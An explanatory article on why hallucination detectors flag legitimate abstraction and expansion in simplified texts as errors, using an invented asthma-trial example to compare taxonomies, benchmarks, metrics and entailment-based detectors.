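# Why hallucination detectors mistake legitimate abstraction and expansion for factual error, and how to separate the two

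## Abstraction, expansion and the question a detector answers

Large language models sometimes write things that are untrue or that are not in the document they were given, which researchers call hallucination. A hallucination detector is a program that checks, often sentence by sentence, whether a source document or known facts support a generated text. This is harder when the task is to simplify or explain a document, because a good explanation has to depart from the document's wording and often has to add to it. Many detectors flag correct sentences of this kind as errors, and some miss false ones.

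An invented example will make this concrete. The drug in it is real and the trial is not. Suppose the source is this short report:

> In a trial, 412 adults with moderate asthma added tiotropium or placebo to their usual inhaler for 12 weeks. The tiotropium group had 19% fewer attacks.

Suppose also that a model has rewritten the report for people with no medical training, and that its drafts include these seven sentences.

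| | Sentence | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| a | Over three months the drug cut attacks by about a fifth. | Yes |
| b | Those who took part had a lung disease. | Yes |
| c | Tiotropium prevents attacks in people with asthma. | No, distorted |
| d | Tiotropium is a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways. | Yes |
| e | Tiotropium is a steroid. | No, false |
| f | The trial ran in nine hospitals. | No, fabricated |
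| g | Picture the airways as pinched hoses. | Yes |

Sentence a rounds twelve weeks to three months and 19% to about a fifth. Both roundings are fair, and the comparison with placebo justifies the word "cut". Sentence b replaces "moderate asthma" with "a lung disease", which is vague but true. Both sentences are examples of abstraction, which restates the source in fewer, simpler or more general words. Sentence d is an example of expansion, which adds a definition, background, an example or an analogy that the source does not contain. The analogy in g is also expansion, and no sensible reader would take it literally. *Elaborative Simplification* (2020) treats such additions as a normal part of simplifying and cites earlier work in which language learners benefited from them.

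Sentence c is the dangerous one, because a patient who believed it might stop using their usual inhaler. The people in the trial were adults with moderate asthma who kept using their usual inhaler, and on tiotropium they still had about four attacks for every five on placebo. Sentence c changes these adults to "people with asthma", leaves out the inhaler and replaces "fewer" with "prevents". It is a distortion, which is a rewording that changes what the source claims.

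Sentence e is false, since tiotropium belongs to a different class of drug. Sentence f is a fabrication, a claim presented as fact that neither the source nor outside knowledge supports. The trial may have run in nine hospitals, but the model had no evidence for that. Sentences d and e both begin "Tiotropium is a", and nothing in the source shows that d is helpful and e is wrong.

### Faithful and factual

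A sentence is faithful if the source supports it. It is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source contains it. Sentence d is factual but not faithful, because any pharmacology reference will confirm it and the trial report will not. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, recommend distinguishing the two terms because some earlier researchers had used "factual" to mean agreement with the source.

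A summary can also be true without being faithful to its source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary containing "water is odorless" would be unfaithful to that passage despite being true, whereas one that repeated the passage's mistake would be faithful.

So a verdict of "hallucination" means little unless the evaluator names the reference used to check the claim. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore want every evaluator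 to state which reference counts as the truth, and which takes precedence when two conflict. They also allow a claim to be labelled unknown, and they count only false claims as hallucinations. Checked against the trial report alone, d is unknown. A detector with only two outputs cannot report an unknown, and it will flag d if it groups unknowns with errors.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

The older vocabulary comes from work on news summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators examine five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by machine systems of the time and one by BBC journalists. They called a hallucination intrinsic when the summary misused material from the article. One system, for instance, called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article mentioned him only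 as a candidate's likely rival. They called a hallucination extrinsic when the summary added material that wasn't in the article. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article counted as neither, so a and b were never errors under their definition.

In the now standard wording from Ji and colleagues, intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output cannot be verified from it. This tighter wording makes c hard to classify. It certainly misuses the source's material, but whether it contradicts the source depends on whether "prevents" means preventing all attacks or only some.

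The extrinsic category is the bigger problem. An annotator decides whether a sentence is extrinsic by checking only the source. The source doesn't mention drug classes or hospitals, so d and f are both labelled extrinsic, as is e. A definition that any textbook would confirm therefore gets the same label as an invented fact about the trial.

Maynez and colleagues anticipated this problem. One of their examples of an extrinsic hallucination is the year 2016 in a journalist's sentence about the London mayoral election. The year is correct but appears nowhere in the article. By their count, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained a hallucination, against 73.1% to 79.3% for the machines. The BBC data exaggerate the problem, because each journalist's summary was the introductory sentence of the article and often carried details that the rest did not repeat. Still, a measure that gives working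 journalists and the summarisers of 2020 similar scores is not measuring truth. Maynez and colleagues argued that additions are acceptable if they are true and make the summary better.

Maynez and colleagues' annotators also checked the machine summaries against outside sources such as Wikipedia, and only about one in nine of the best system's hallucinated summaries passed. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a much higher share of true content in summaries from the same BBC collection. They took 800 summaries by a newer system, BART, and checked each name, date and number separately. Excluding 55 items that garbled the article, 441 of the items it did not support were true and 421 were false. The two results can both be right because Maynez and colleagues passed a summary only if all three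 annotators judged the whole of it true, so a single false detail was enough to fail it. The item-by-item count is more useful for deciding what to do about a single flagged detail, and on that count a detail absent from the source was about as likely to be true as false.

Later models produce a similar mixture. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 summary sentences, including some by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. About 12% were fabricated. Another 9% or so were true but could be confirmed only with outside knowledge, meaning facts about the world that are neither in the source nor part of knowing the language.

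The word "extrinsic" has picked up other meanings. Bao and colleagues reserve it for additions that are also not factual, so e and f count but d does not. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) apply it to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. That definition may suit a developer who wants the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but users of a detector can rarely inspect the training data. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, describe how the use of "hallucination" also spread, from text unfaithful to a source to text that is false about the world. It therefore helps to check how each paper defines these terms before comparing papers.

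### What the detector compares the text with

Detectors come in many kinds, and Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, catalogue more than a dozen, including some that read a model's internal activity. Four families matter here because they work from the text alone:

- An entailment detector estimates whether the source, if true, makes the generated sentence true.
- An entity check picks out names, dates and numbers in the generated text and looks for them in the source.
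- A retrieval checker splits the text into separate claims and searches a collection of documents for evidence on each.
- An LLM judge is a large language model that somebody has prompted to decide whether a text is supported.

The first two mostly test faithfulness, whatever they are called. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores correlated at 0.43 with human ratings of faithfulness and at 0.26 with human ratings of factuality. Cao and colleagues tried a very simple entity check, which only looked for the entity in the article. It matched the human labels 93% of the time on whether the article supported the entity and 81% on whether the entity was factually correct. Whether a retrieval checker tests faithfulness or factuality depends on the collection it searches, and for an LLM judge it depends on the prompt.

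Which answers a language model flags as hallucinated depends heavily on its prompt. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 model-written answers to quiz-style questions, each with a short reference answer. Their annotator marked an answer wrong only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false detail, which left 401 wrong answers and 499 acceptable ones. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label the same answers. When they asked it whether the reference supported each answer, it flagged 381 of the 499 acceptable answers and missed 4 of the 401 wrong ones. When they asked whether each answer was factually correct, and told it to distinguish information absent from the reference from information contradicted by it, it flagged 76 acceptable answers and missed 47 wrong ones.

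The second prompt also had more structure, so Valjakka and colleagues ran a control with a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt did not detectably improve results, and a terse version of the correctness prompt did no worse than the full one. When they removed the extra material from some answers and kept the faithfulness prompt, the share of acceptable answers flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that elaboration caused more than half of the false flags. Using a stronger model does not by itself solve the problem. On the same faithfulness prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 84 acceptable answers, so two leading models can apply the same instruction very differently.

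The size of this effect probably won't carry over to rewritten documents. A quiz answer of a few words supports so little that almost any elaboration goes beyond it, whereas a full report supports far more. The direction should still carry over, because d goes beyond the trial report in the same way that a true elaboration goes beyond a quiz answer. Valjakka and colleagues say the faithfulness question is often the right one for summaries, and someone who wants a bare summary of the trial has good reason to want d flagged.

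### Counting the mistakes

Evaluators need a few standard measures to compare detectors, and ten sentences are enough to show how those measures work. The ten are the earlier seven plus three that copy the source almost word for word. Three of the ten are errors (c, e and f), and the other seven are acceptable. A hypothetical detector gives each sentence a suspicion score from 0 to 100: f gets 95, d 90, e 85, b 60, c 40, a 30, g 20, and the three copies get 10, 8 and 5. It flags the four that score above 50, which are f, d, e and b.

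Sentences b and d are false alarms, which are acceptable sentences that the detector flags as errors. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are errors, here two of four, or 50%. Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags, here two of three, or 67%, because the detector missed c.

Precision or recall alone can make a detector look better than it is. When Ding and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, its precision was 90% and its recall 21%, so its flags were nearly always correct but it missed most errors. In the experiment with GPT-5.4, the counts imply that changing the question raised precision from 51% to 82% and lowered recall from 99% to 88%.

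Plain accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. The toy detector is right about seven sentences in ten, but so is a detector that never flags anything. Balanced accuracy separates the two by averaging the accuracy on errors and the accuracy on acceptable sentences. The toy detector scores 67% on errors and 71% (five of seven) on acceptable sentences, so its balanced accuracy is 69%. The detector that never flags anything scores 0% and 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

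All of these depend on the cut-off of 50, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that the detector scores a random error as more suspect than a random acceptable sentence, with ties counting half. Three errors and seven acceptable sentences make 21 pairs. Sentence f outscores all seven acceptable sentences, e outscores six and c outscores five, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Despite this respectable AUROC, no cut-off can clear d and still catch e, because d has the higher score. Raising the cut-off to 70 removes the false alarm on b but not the one on d, the definition.

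If the hospital that commissioned the rewrite forbade any factual addition, sentence d would become an error, and every score would change even though the detector stayed the same.

| Measure | Definitions allowed | Definitions forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 50% | 75% |
| Recall | 67% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Belikova and Rykov note that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so it helps to know how a benchmark's makers handled sentences like d. Ding and colleagues removed them before calculating precision, recall and balanced accuracy. Their best detector, GPT-5 with access to retrieved web pages, reached 83.6% balanced accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure how often it would flag a correct definition.

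## Deciding what a text is allowed to add

When a detector flags sentence d and a human annotator accepts it, they may be applying different rules about what a text may add, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the detector made a mistake. Often nobody has written either rule down.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined how often fact-checking benchmarks have wrong or debatable labels. The researchers drew 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Each example had a document and a statement that the benchmark's makers had labelled as supported or unsupported. Four language models checked every statement. Where a model disagreed with the label, three LLM judges reviewed its reasoning, and the researchers kept the example only if all three approved. They then read the remaining 344 disagreements themselves. The benchmark's label was wrong in 117, the right label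 was open to debate in 159, and the model was plainly wrong in 68.

The screening favoured the models because it threw out disagreements in which the models' reasoning looked poor. So models are probably at fault in more than 68 out of every 344 disagreements. But the 276 doubtful labels make up about 16% of all examples, and correcting or removing them changed the order of the detectors. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth.

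Some of these disputes also appear in the trial example. About a fifth of the ambiguous cases depended on knowledge that some readers have and others lack, as in d. A tenth involved rounding, as in a. Most of the others involved vague wording, or a document that left out a detail such as a person's full name.

Kim and colleagues sorted 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles by how they define the word. Of these, 36 defined it as any factual error, 32 as an error that sounds confident or plausible, 19 as output unfaithful to a source, and 4 as output that is inconsistent with itself. The third definition is the only one that makes d an error. The count probably understates the amount of work on faithfulness to sources, since many papers on summaries use "faithfulness" in their titles instead.

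Kim and colleagues want to count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a model that admits it is unsure has not hallucinated. That makes sense for quiz questions, where "I don't know" is an honest answer. It works less well for the trial report, because "the trial may have run in nine hospitals" is as much an invention as f.

### Three possible rules

The strictest rule allows only what the source supports. A looser one also allows common knowledge, and the loosest allows any fact that someone can check. In the trial example, the choice of rule affects only sentence d. Sentences a and b pass under all three rules, sentences c, e and f fail under all three, and sentence g states no fact. Sentence d fails the strictest rule and passes the loosest. Under the middle rule, the result depends on whose knowledge counts as common, since a pharmacist knows what a bronchodilator is and most patients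 don't.

The strict rule suits legal work. Someone who reads a summary of a contract needs to know what that contract says. Contracts often define their own terms, so a summary that adds the usual meaning of "business day" may be wrong. The rule also suits summaries of a patient's notes, because a doctor could mistake a true remark about a disease for a finding about the patient.

The middle rule is more natural for news, because reporters routinely assume that readers know who a president is or which sport a famous club plays. But common knowledge varies between readers and goes out of date. A football fan knows which club is bottom of the league this week but may not remember next year.

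Teaching needs the loosest rule. A lesson built on a short text has to bring in definitions, background and examples, or the pupils may not follow it. But somebody must check every addition, because pupils are poorly equipped to notice a false one.

It is harder to choose a rule for medical writing for patients. Patients need definitions like d, so the strict rule would make the text worse. But even true additions can do harm. If a leaflet put correct general advice about doses next to the trial result, a patient might change their treatment because of it. It seems better to allow some kinds of checkable fact, such as definitions, and forbid others.

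### The "according to" test

The best-known version of the strict rule is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). An annotator puts "according to the source" in front of a sentence, and the sentence passes if a "generic hearer" would affirm the result with a chosen level of confidence. For example, "According to the report, the drug cut attacks by about a fifth" passes, but "According to the report, tiotropium is a bronchodilator" fails because the report doesn't include that fact.

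Annotators first decide, without seeing the source, whether they can understand the text. A summary that says "he was 25 years old" fails at this stage if nothing shows who "he" is. Annotators then see the source and apply the test. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at first was crucial because it kept annotators strict about unclear text.

Rashkin and colleagues tried the test on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with 200 summaries from each system and five annotators for each summary. Among the summaries that annotators could understand, 99.4% of those from a system that copies sentences from the article passed, as did 87.2% of those from a system that rewrites them and 54.1% of the journalists' own highlights. One set of highlights failed because it said the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league, which wasn't in the article. Rashkin and colleagues suspect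 the journalist expected sports readers to know this.

The strict rule therefore favours copying and gives low marks to text that professionals wrote for real readers. That is acceptable if the aim is to check whether a source backs each statement, which is all that AIS measures. Rashkin and colleagues let users decide what their own texts may add.

The generic hearer is the weak point. Ding and colleagues object that real annotators differ in culture and expertise, and that guidelines often don't specify how much outside knowledge annotators may use. Rashkin and colleagues had conceded much of this, noting that anyone who adds up the running times of three films to get the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy has to know that those films are the trilogy.

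One attempt to limit the problem was to tell annotators to assume nothing beyond the text, but this produces odd results. In an example from the guidelines, a summary calls a rugby team "the sarries", and the name is marked as unsupported. It is a common nickname for Saracens, the club the article is about, and a rugby fan would have accepted it. In another case, three of the five annotators failed a model's answer that referred to "Ann Veneman" where the document referred to "Veneman".

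### FaithBench and its grey areas

Bao and colleagues designed their benchmark, *FaithBench*, to record such cases instead of forcing a yes or no. It has four labels:

- Consistent text has the support of the source.
- Benign text clearly goes beyond the source, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- Questionable text is text that some people would call a hallucination and others would not.
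- Unwanted text is a clear hallucination with no such excuse.

Sentence d would be benign, and e and f unwanted. Sentence c would probably be unwanted too, since Bao and colleagues use that label when "penguins cannot fly" becomes "no birds can fly". Sentence a might be questionable. They use "questionable" when, for example, a train 2 hours 45 minutes late in the source becomes "almost 3 hours" late in the summary.

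The benchmark has 660 summaries, which ten language models wrote from 66 passages. To get hard cases, Bao and colleagues picked passages on which popular detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspect parts of each summary, and the worst label became the label for the whole summary.

Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.748 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.58 when they merged benign with consistent and kept questionable as a third class. Both figures overstate how well the annotators agreed independently, because they had already discussed their disagreements. When they worked alone in the first round, agreement was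 sometimes as low as 0.

Two of the published examples show how hard it is to label additions consistently. One summary called *Finding Dory* a film, although the passage mentioned only its directors and screenplay, and this addition was labeled benign. Another passage reported 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries as of 22 February 2020. Its summary called them cases of "the disease", which was labeled unwanted because the passage never mentioned a disease. Most readers would find the second inference as easy as the first.

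The choice of rule also changes which language model looks best. The table gives the share of each model's summaries that count as hallucinated, with its rank among the ten models in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.34% (1st) | 52.46% (1st) | 65.57% (2nd) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.18% (4th) | 62.30% (5th) | 83.61% (7th) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.49% (9th) | 75.41% (8th) | 83.61% (7th) |

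Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 21 points better than Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, if only unwanted content counts, but the two tie if every addition counts. In 21% of Claude's summaries, the worst problem was an addition that the annotators thought harmless. The exact ranks matter less, since the percentages imply only about 60 summaries per model and a single summary separates third place from fourth.

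*FaithBench* is also known for its low detector scores. The twelve detectors that Bao and colleagues tested had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, close to chance. The choice of passages explains part of this. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on a summary, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such summaries is 50% however good they are elsewhere. But this can't explain all of it, because GPT-4-Turbo wasn't used to choose the passages and still reached only 57.65%.

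The scoring rule may also have contributed. Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as errors and benign ones as acceptable, so a detector designed to flag everything missing from the source would lose marks on every benign summary. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how a detector will do on ordinary summaries.

### Defining the boundary by entailment

Ding and colleagues think the two middle labels are too subjective. "Benign" depends on whether a reader welcomes the addition and "questionable" on whom one asks, so neither gives an annotator anything definite to check. They found cases where the labelling had gone wrong. One passage described the shortlist in the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary gave the year as 2014. All the annotators called that consistent, although nobody could work out the year from the passage alone. In another, a golfer hit two of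 the five holes-in-one made that day, and the five together equalled a record. The summary said he had tied the record by himself. That is false, but one of the four annotators called it benign and two called it questionable.

Their own benchmark, VeriGray, classifies sentences by entailment rather than by the reader's reaction. Let D be the source document, s the sentence, and E outside knowledge. D ⊨ s means D entails s, and ¬s means s is false. Each share is out of all 2,044 sentences.

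| Label | Condition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in s | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but D lacks such an equivalent for some part of s | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D and E together entail s | about 9% |
| Fabricated | D entails neither s nor ¬s, and D and E together do not entail s | about 12% |
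| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | about 3% |

Annotators use a decision tree to label each sentence. They first ask whether the sentence states any fact, and label it No-Fact if it doesn't, as with an offer such as "would you like to learn more?" If it does, they ask whether the document entails it. If so, they decide only whether the support is explicit or implicit. If not, they check whether the document contradicts the sentence and whether outside knowledge would supply the missing support. They label a sentence Ambiguous if it has two readings that lead to different labels, which happened less than 1% of the time.

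VeriGray's main example of Out-Dependent comes from an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, which says that in 1963 he became the youngest person to put on a green jacket, and that he received his sixth in 1986. The summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. This follows from the article only for readers who know, as golf fans do, that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Under VeriGray's scheme, the two annotators label the sentence Out-Dependent and attach a web page that confirms the connection, so they no longer have to argue about whether it is common knowledge.

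Anyone who uses the data can then choose whether to allow outside knowledge. About 15% of the sentences are errors if it is allowed, and about 24% if it is not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared seventh place under the strictest count in *FaithBench*, but in VeriGray it had the lowest share of fabricated and contradicting sentences, at 3%, compared with 6% for the newer GPT-5. Ding and colleagues reused documents and summaries from *FaithBench* but counted sentences instead of whole summaries, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, much of the difference must come from how each count treats true additions.

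The trial example exposes gaps in the scheme. The definition of Fabricated covers both e, which is false, and f, which nobody can check, although an editor would want to know which is which. The line between knowing a language and knowing the world is also blurry. Any dictionary describes asthma as a disease of the lungs, which is why b counts as supported, but a medical dictionary also describes tiotropium as a bronchodilator.

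The third gap is more dangerous because an annotator could accept a distortion of the trial as correct background. Medical references confirm that tiotropium reduces attacks in some people with asthma, so an annotator who read c loosely could label it Out-Dependent.

### A written rule for the trial report

Separating two kinds of claim can close that last gap. A claim about the source concerns the events, people or study the source reports, and as a rule only the source can support it. A claim about the world is a general one, such as a definition, and other references can support it.

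A rule also needs to specify those references. Liu and colleagues recommend a limited reference with a fixed version, such as a particular set of clinical guidelines, because no complete record of the truth exists. They also recommend that the evaluator state what information was available to the model. Their definition classifies f as unknown, not as a hallucination, so the rule must separately specify whether f fails.

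Suppose the hospital wants its leaflet to explain medical terms but not to give advice. The model sees only the trial report. The hospital could give its annotators this rule:

1. Use the trial report, one standard English dictionary and the hospital's current drug formulary. Note the editions. Nothing else counts as evidence.
2. Split each sentence into separate claims. Skip questions, invitations and comparisons that state no fact. If one claim fails, the sentence fails.
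3. A claim about the trial, or about how well the drug works, passes only if the report supports it. Use the dictionary only for the meanings of words. The claim may be vaguer than the report but not stronger or wider. A rounded number must be within a tenth of the original.
4. A general claim that explains something in the report passes if the dictionary or the formulary confirms it. Write down the entry. If neither confirms it, the claim fails.
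5. Advice about treatment fails even if it is correct.
6. Words such as "may" or "probably" do not rescue a claim that lacks support.
7. If the report and the formulary conflict, or two reasonable readings give different verdicts, send the sentence to a pharmacist.

Sentence a passes under clause 3, since three months is about 13 weeks and a fifth is close to 19%. Sentence b passes under the same clause, using the dictionary. Sentence c fails under clause 3 because it is about how well the drug works, though it looks like a general claim about the world. The formulary confirms d but not e. Sentence f fails even if a public register of trials shows nine hospitals, because the register is not on the list. The hospital could add the register if it wanted such details. Annotators skip g under clause 2.

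The figure of a tenth in clause 3 is arbitrary. Another hospital might prefer a twentieth, and sentence (a) would then fail. It is more important that two annotators who apply the same clause to the same sentence should reach the same verdict.

The hospital can find out whether they do by giving both annotators the same new sentences and comparing their answers before the two discuss them. Rashkin and colleagues began with a pilot like this on 50 to 100 examples. They made annotators justify every rating in writing, rewrote the instructions where the same errors kept appearing, and later added difficult cases to the guidelines. Worked examples can also help an LLM judge. When Seo and colleagues put nine of them in the prompt, 11 of the 12 language models they tested became more accurate, possibly because a short instruction can't cover every odd case.

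## Why entailment detectors reject paraphrase and combined sentences

The entailment model inside a detector compares a premise, which is all or part of the source, with a hypothesis, which is a generated sentence. It returns three probabilities that add up to 1, one each for whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The sentence "The tiotropium group had 19% more attacks" contradicts the trial report. Sentences d, e and f are neutral.

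Most detectors reduce these three outputs to two verdicts. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) counts both neutral and contradicted as "not supported", and *MiniCheck* (2024) merges the same two labels in its training data. When a dashboard displays that verdict as "hallucination" or "factual error", it marks a claim as wrong even if the source just doesn't state it.

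A detector could instead flag only contradictions. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, includes one that works this way. This detector collects several other answers from the same language model and measures how strongly they contradict each sentence of the original answer. The same scoring applied to the trial report would clear sentence d, but also e and f.

### What a perfect entailment model would accept

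Entailment does allow some background knowledge. Under the definition Cattan and colleagues use, a text entails a hypothesis if the text and some background knowledge together establish it, and the background knowledge alone does not. Sentence b meets this definition. The report says the participants had asthma, and we know from background knowledge that asthma is a lung disease, but neither alone shows that the participants had a lung disease. Sentence d does not meet it, because a pharmacology textbook establishes d without the report. So a model that doesn't label d as entailed is working correctly, and better engineering won't remove that false alarm.

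Sentence b also replaces a narrow term with a broader one, which is safe in some sentences and unsafe in others. All adults with asthma are people with a lung disease, and the table shows what follows when a writer swaps one term for the other or makes a similar change.

| Original | Rewritten | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with asthma took part. | People with a lung disease took part. | Yes |
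| No adults with asthma improved. | No people with a lung disease improved. | No |
| No people with a lung disease improved. | No adults with asthma improved. | Yes |
| All the participants had asthma. | All the participants had a lung disease. | Yes |
| All adults with asthma need an inhaler. | All people with a lung disease need an inhaler. | No |
| The group had fewer asthma attacks. | The group had fewer health problems. | No |

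If some members of a group did something, then some members of any larger group containing it did too, so a term after "some" can safely be replaced with a broader one. "No" reverses the direction. "No adults with asthma improved" doesn't imply "no people with lung disease improved", because a child or somebody with bronchitis might have. With "all", the term's position matters. "All participants had asthma" implies "all participants had lung disease", but "all people with asthma need inhalers" doesn't imply that all people with lung disease need them. "Fewer asthma attacks" doesn't imply "fewer health problems" either, since a group can have fewer attacks and more side effects. An editor who sees "no", "all", "fewer", "only" or "without" near a simplified term should therefore check whether the new term is broader or narrower than the original.

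Sentence c makes this kind of unsafe change by turning the trial's adults with moderate asthma into "people with asthma". A perfect entailment model would therefore accept a and b and reject c, d, e and f. Under the hospital's rule, its only mistake would be rejecting d. Real entailment detectors often reject a as well.

### Matching sentences in pairs

Entailment models learn mostly from short texts and do badly when given a whole document at once. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) note that the average premise in widely used training sets is 16 to 80 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while the documents in their own benchmark average 2,566 tokens. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) cite an early test in which entailment models reached 52% accuracy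 at spotting inconsistent summaries, barely above guessing. They also describe an example in which a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a summary, although the document didn't support the summary's last sentence.

Their solution, also called SummaC, splits the document and the summary into sentences and runs the entailment model on every pair. The results form a matrix in which E<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that document sentence i entails summary sentence j. The simpler version of SummaC keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages these over the N sentences of the summary:

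score = (1/N) Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>i</sub> E<sub>ij</sub>

In the example, the highest entailment scores for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary's average score is 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, it would be 0.985. This version had a balanced accuracy of 72.1% on six sets of news summaries. A second version, which is trained on all the scores for each sentence instead of only the highest, reached 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for the best method that didn't use entailment.

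The trial report has two sentences. One describes the participants and the 12 weeks, and the other gives the result. The matrix might look like this, with invented scores and a pass mark of 0.5.

| Generated sentence | Participants and duration | Result | Best match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (cut attacks by about a fifth) | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.38 | Flagged |
| b (a lung disease) | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.91 | Passed |
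| c (prevents attacks) | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.57 | Passed |
| d (bronchodilator) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Flagged |
| e (steroid) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Flagged |
| f (nine hospitals) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Flagged |

Sentence a needs both sentences of the report. The result sentence contains the 19%, and the other contains the duration. Neither entails the whole of a, so the best match score is low and SummaC flags a sentence that the report fully supports. Lowering the pass mark to 0.35 would let a pass, but c would still pass too.

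Another problem with averaging is that a correct definition lowers the score as much as an invented fact does. A leaflet consisting of b and d would score 0.47, the same as one consisting of b and f.

Laban and colleagues knew about both problems. They mention that an entailment model might fail on a summary sentence that merges several document sentences, so they tried comparing each summary sentence with blocks of two neighbouring document sentences. This raised accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.7%. They call a summary that adds true background "accurate but inconsistent", and they chose to count it as an error because the summarisers of the time usually got such additions wrong.

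A version of SummaC trained only on the entailment model's entailment probability did slightly better than one trained only on its contradiction probability, with 74.4% accuracy against 72.5%. But the benchmark counts true additions as errors, so a detector scores higher by flagging additions such as d. The comparison therefore doesn't show which output a hospital that permits definitions should use.

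Merged sentences are common. Zhang and colleagues estimated from word overlap that 18% to 48% of summary sentences combine material from more than one document sentence, depending on document type. In at least half of these cases, the document sentences were too far apart to fit in a window of five. In government reports and chemistry papers, about two-thirds of the cases were spread over 15 sentences or more. Blocks of two neighbouring sentences would work for the trial report, which has only two sentences, but not for most real documents.

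### Detectors that reward copying

Sentence a is also at a disadvantage because only 3 of its 11 words appear in the trial report, compared with 5 of the 7 words in sentence c. A detector that relied on shared words would score sentence c, the distortion, above sentence a, the fair summary.

Some older detectors seem to have done just that. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) examined two that rely on entailment, FactCC and DAE. FactCC's designers trained it on sentences they had altered by rule, while DAE checks the grammatical links within a sentence one at a time. The study compared both detectors' scores with human ratings of summaries from 16 systems, and with density, the average length of the passages a summary copies from the article.

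| Detector | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

DAE and FactCC scores tracked copying more closely than they tracked human judgement. Density, which measures copying and ignores meaning, agreed with the human ratings about as well as DAE did and better than FactCC did.

Durmus and colleagues then tested how often each measure could pick the more faithful of two summarisation systems. Over all pairs of systems, FactCC was right 79% of the time, DAE 80% and density 81%. When they repeated the test on systems that copied relatively little but still had human ratings above 4.5 out of 5, FactCC and DAE both fell to 38%, which is below chance. The drop of about 40 points is hard to dismiss, although the exact figure is uncertain because the group contained few systems and their ratings were similar.

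They also tried to train a detector not to rely on density. They added a second component that tried to predict density from the detector's internal representation of the text, and penalised the detector whenever that component succeeded. The new detector was right 59% of the time on the difficult group and 85% of the time overall. Without the penalty, the same model was right only 28% of the time on the difficult group, so the penalty probably caused the improvement.

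FactCC and DAE are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how a detector built in 2026 will perform. But at least one detector still relied on copied words in 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that their own method gave some false sentences scores close to 1. In the sample they read, most of these sentences differed from the source only in a few words or in word order. An example would be "The placebo group had 19% fewer attacks", which changes one word of the trial report and reverses the result.

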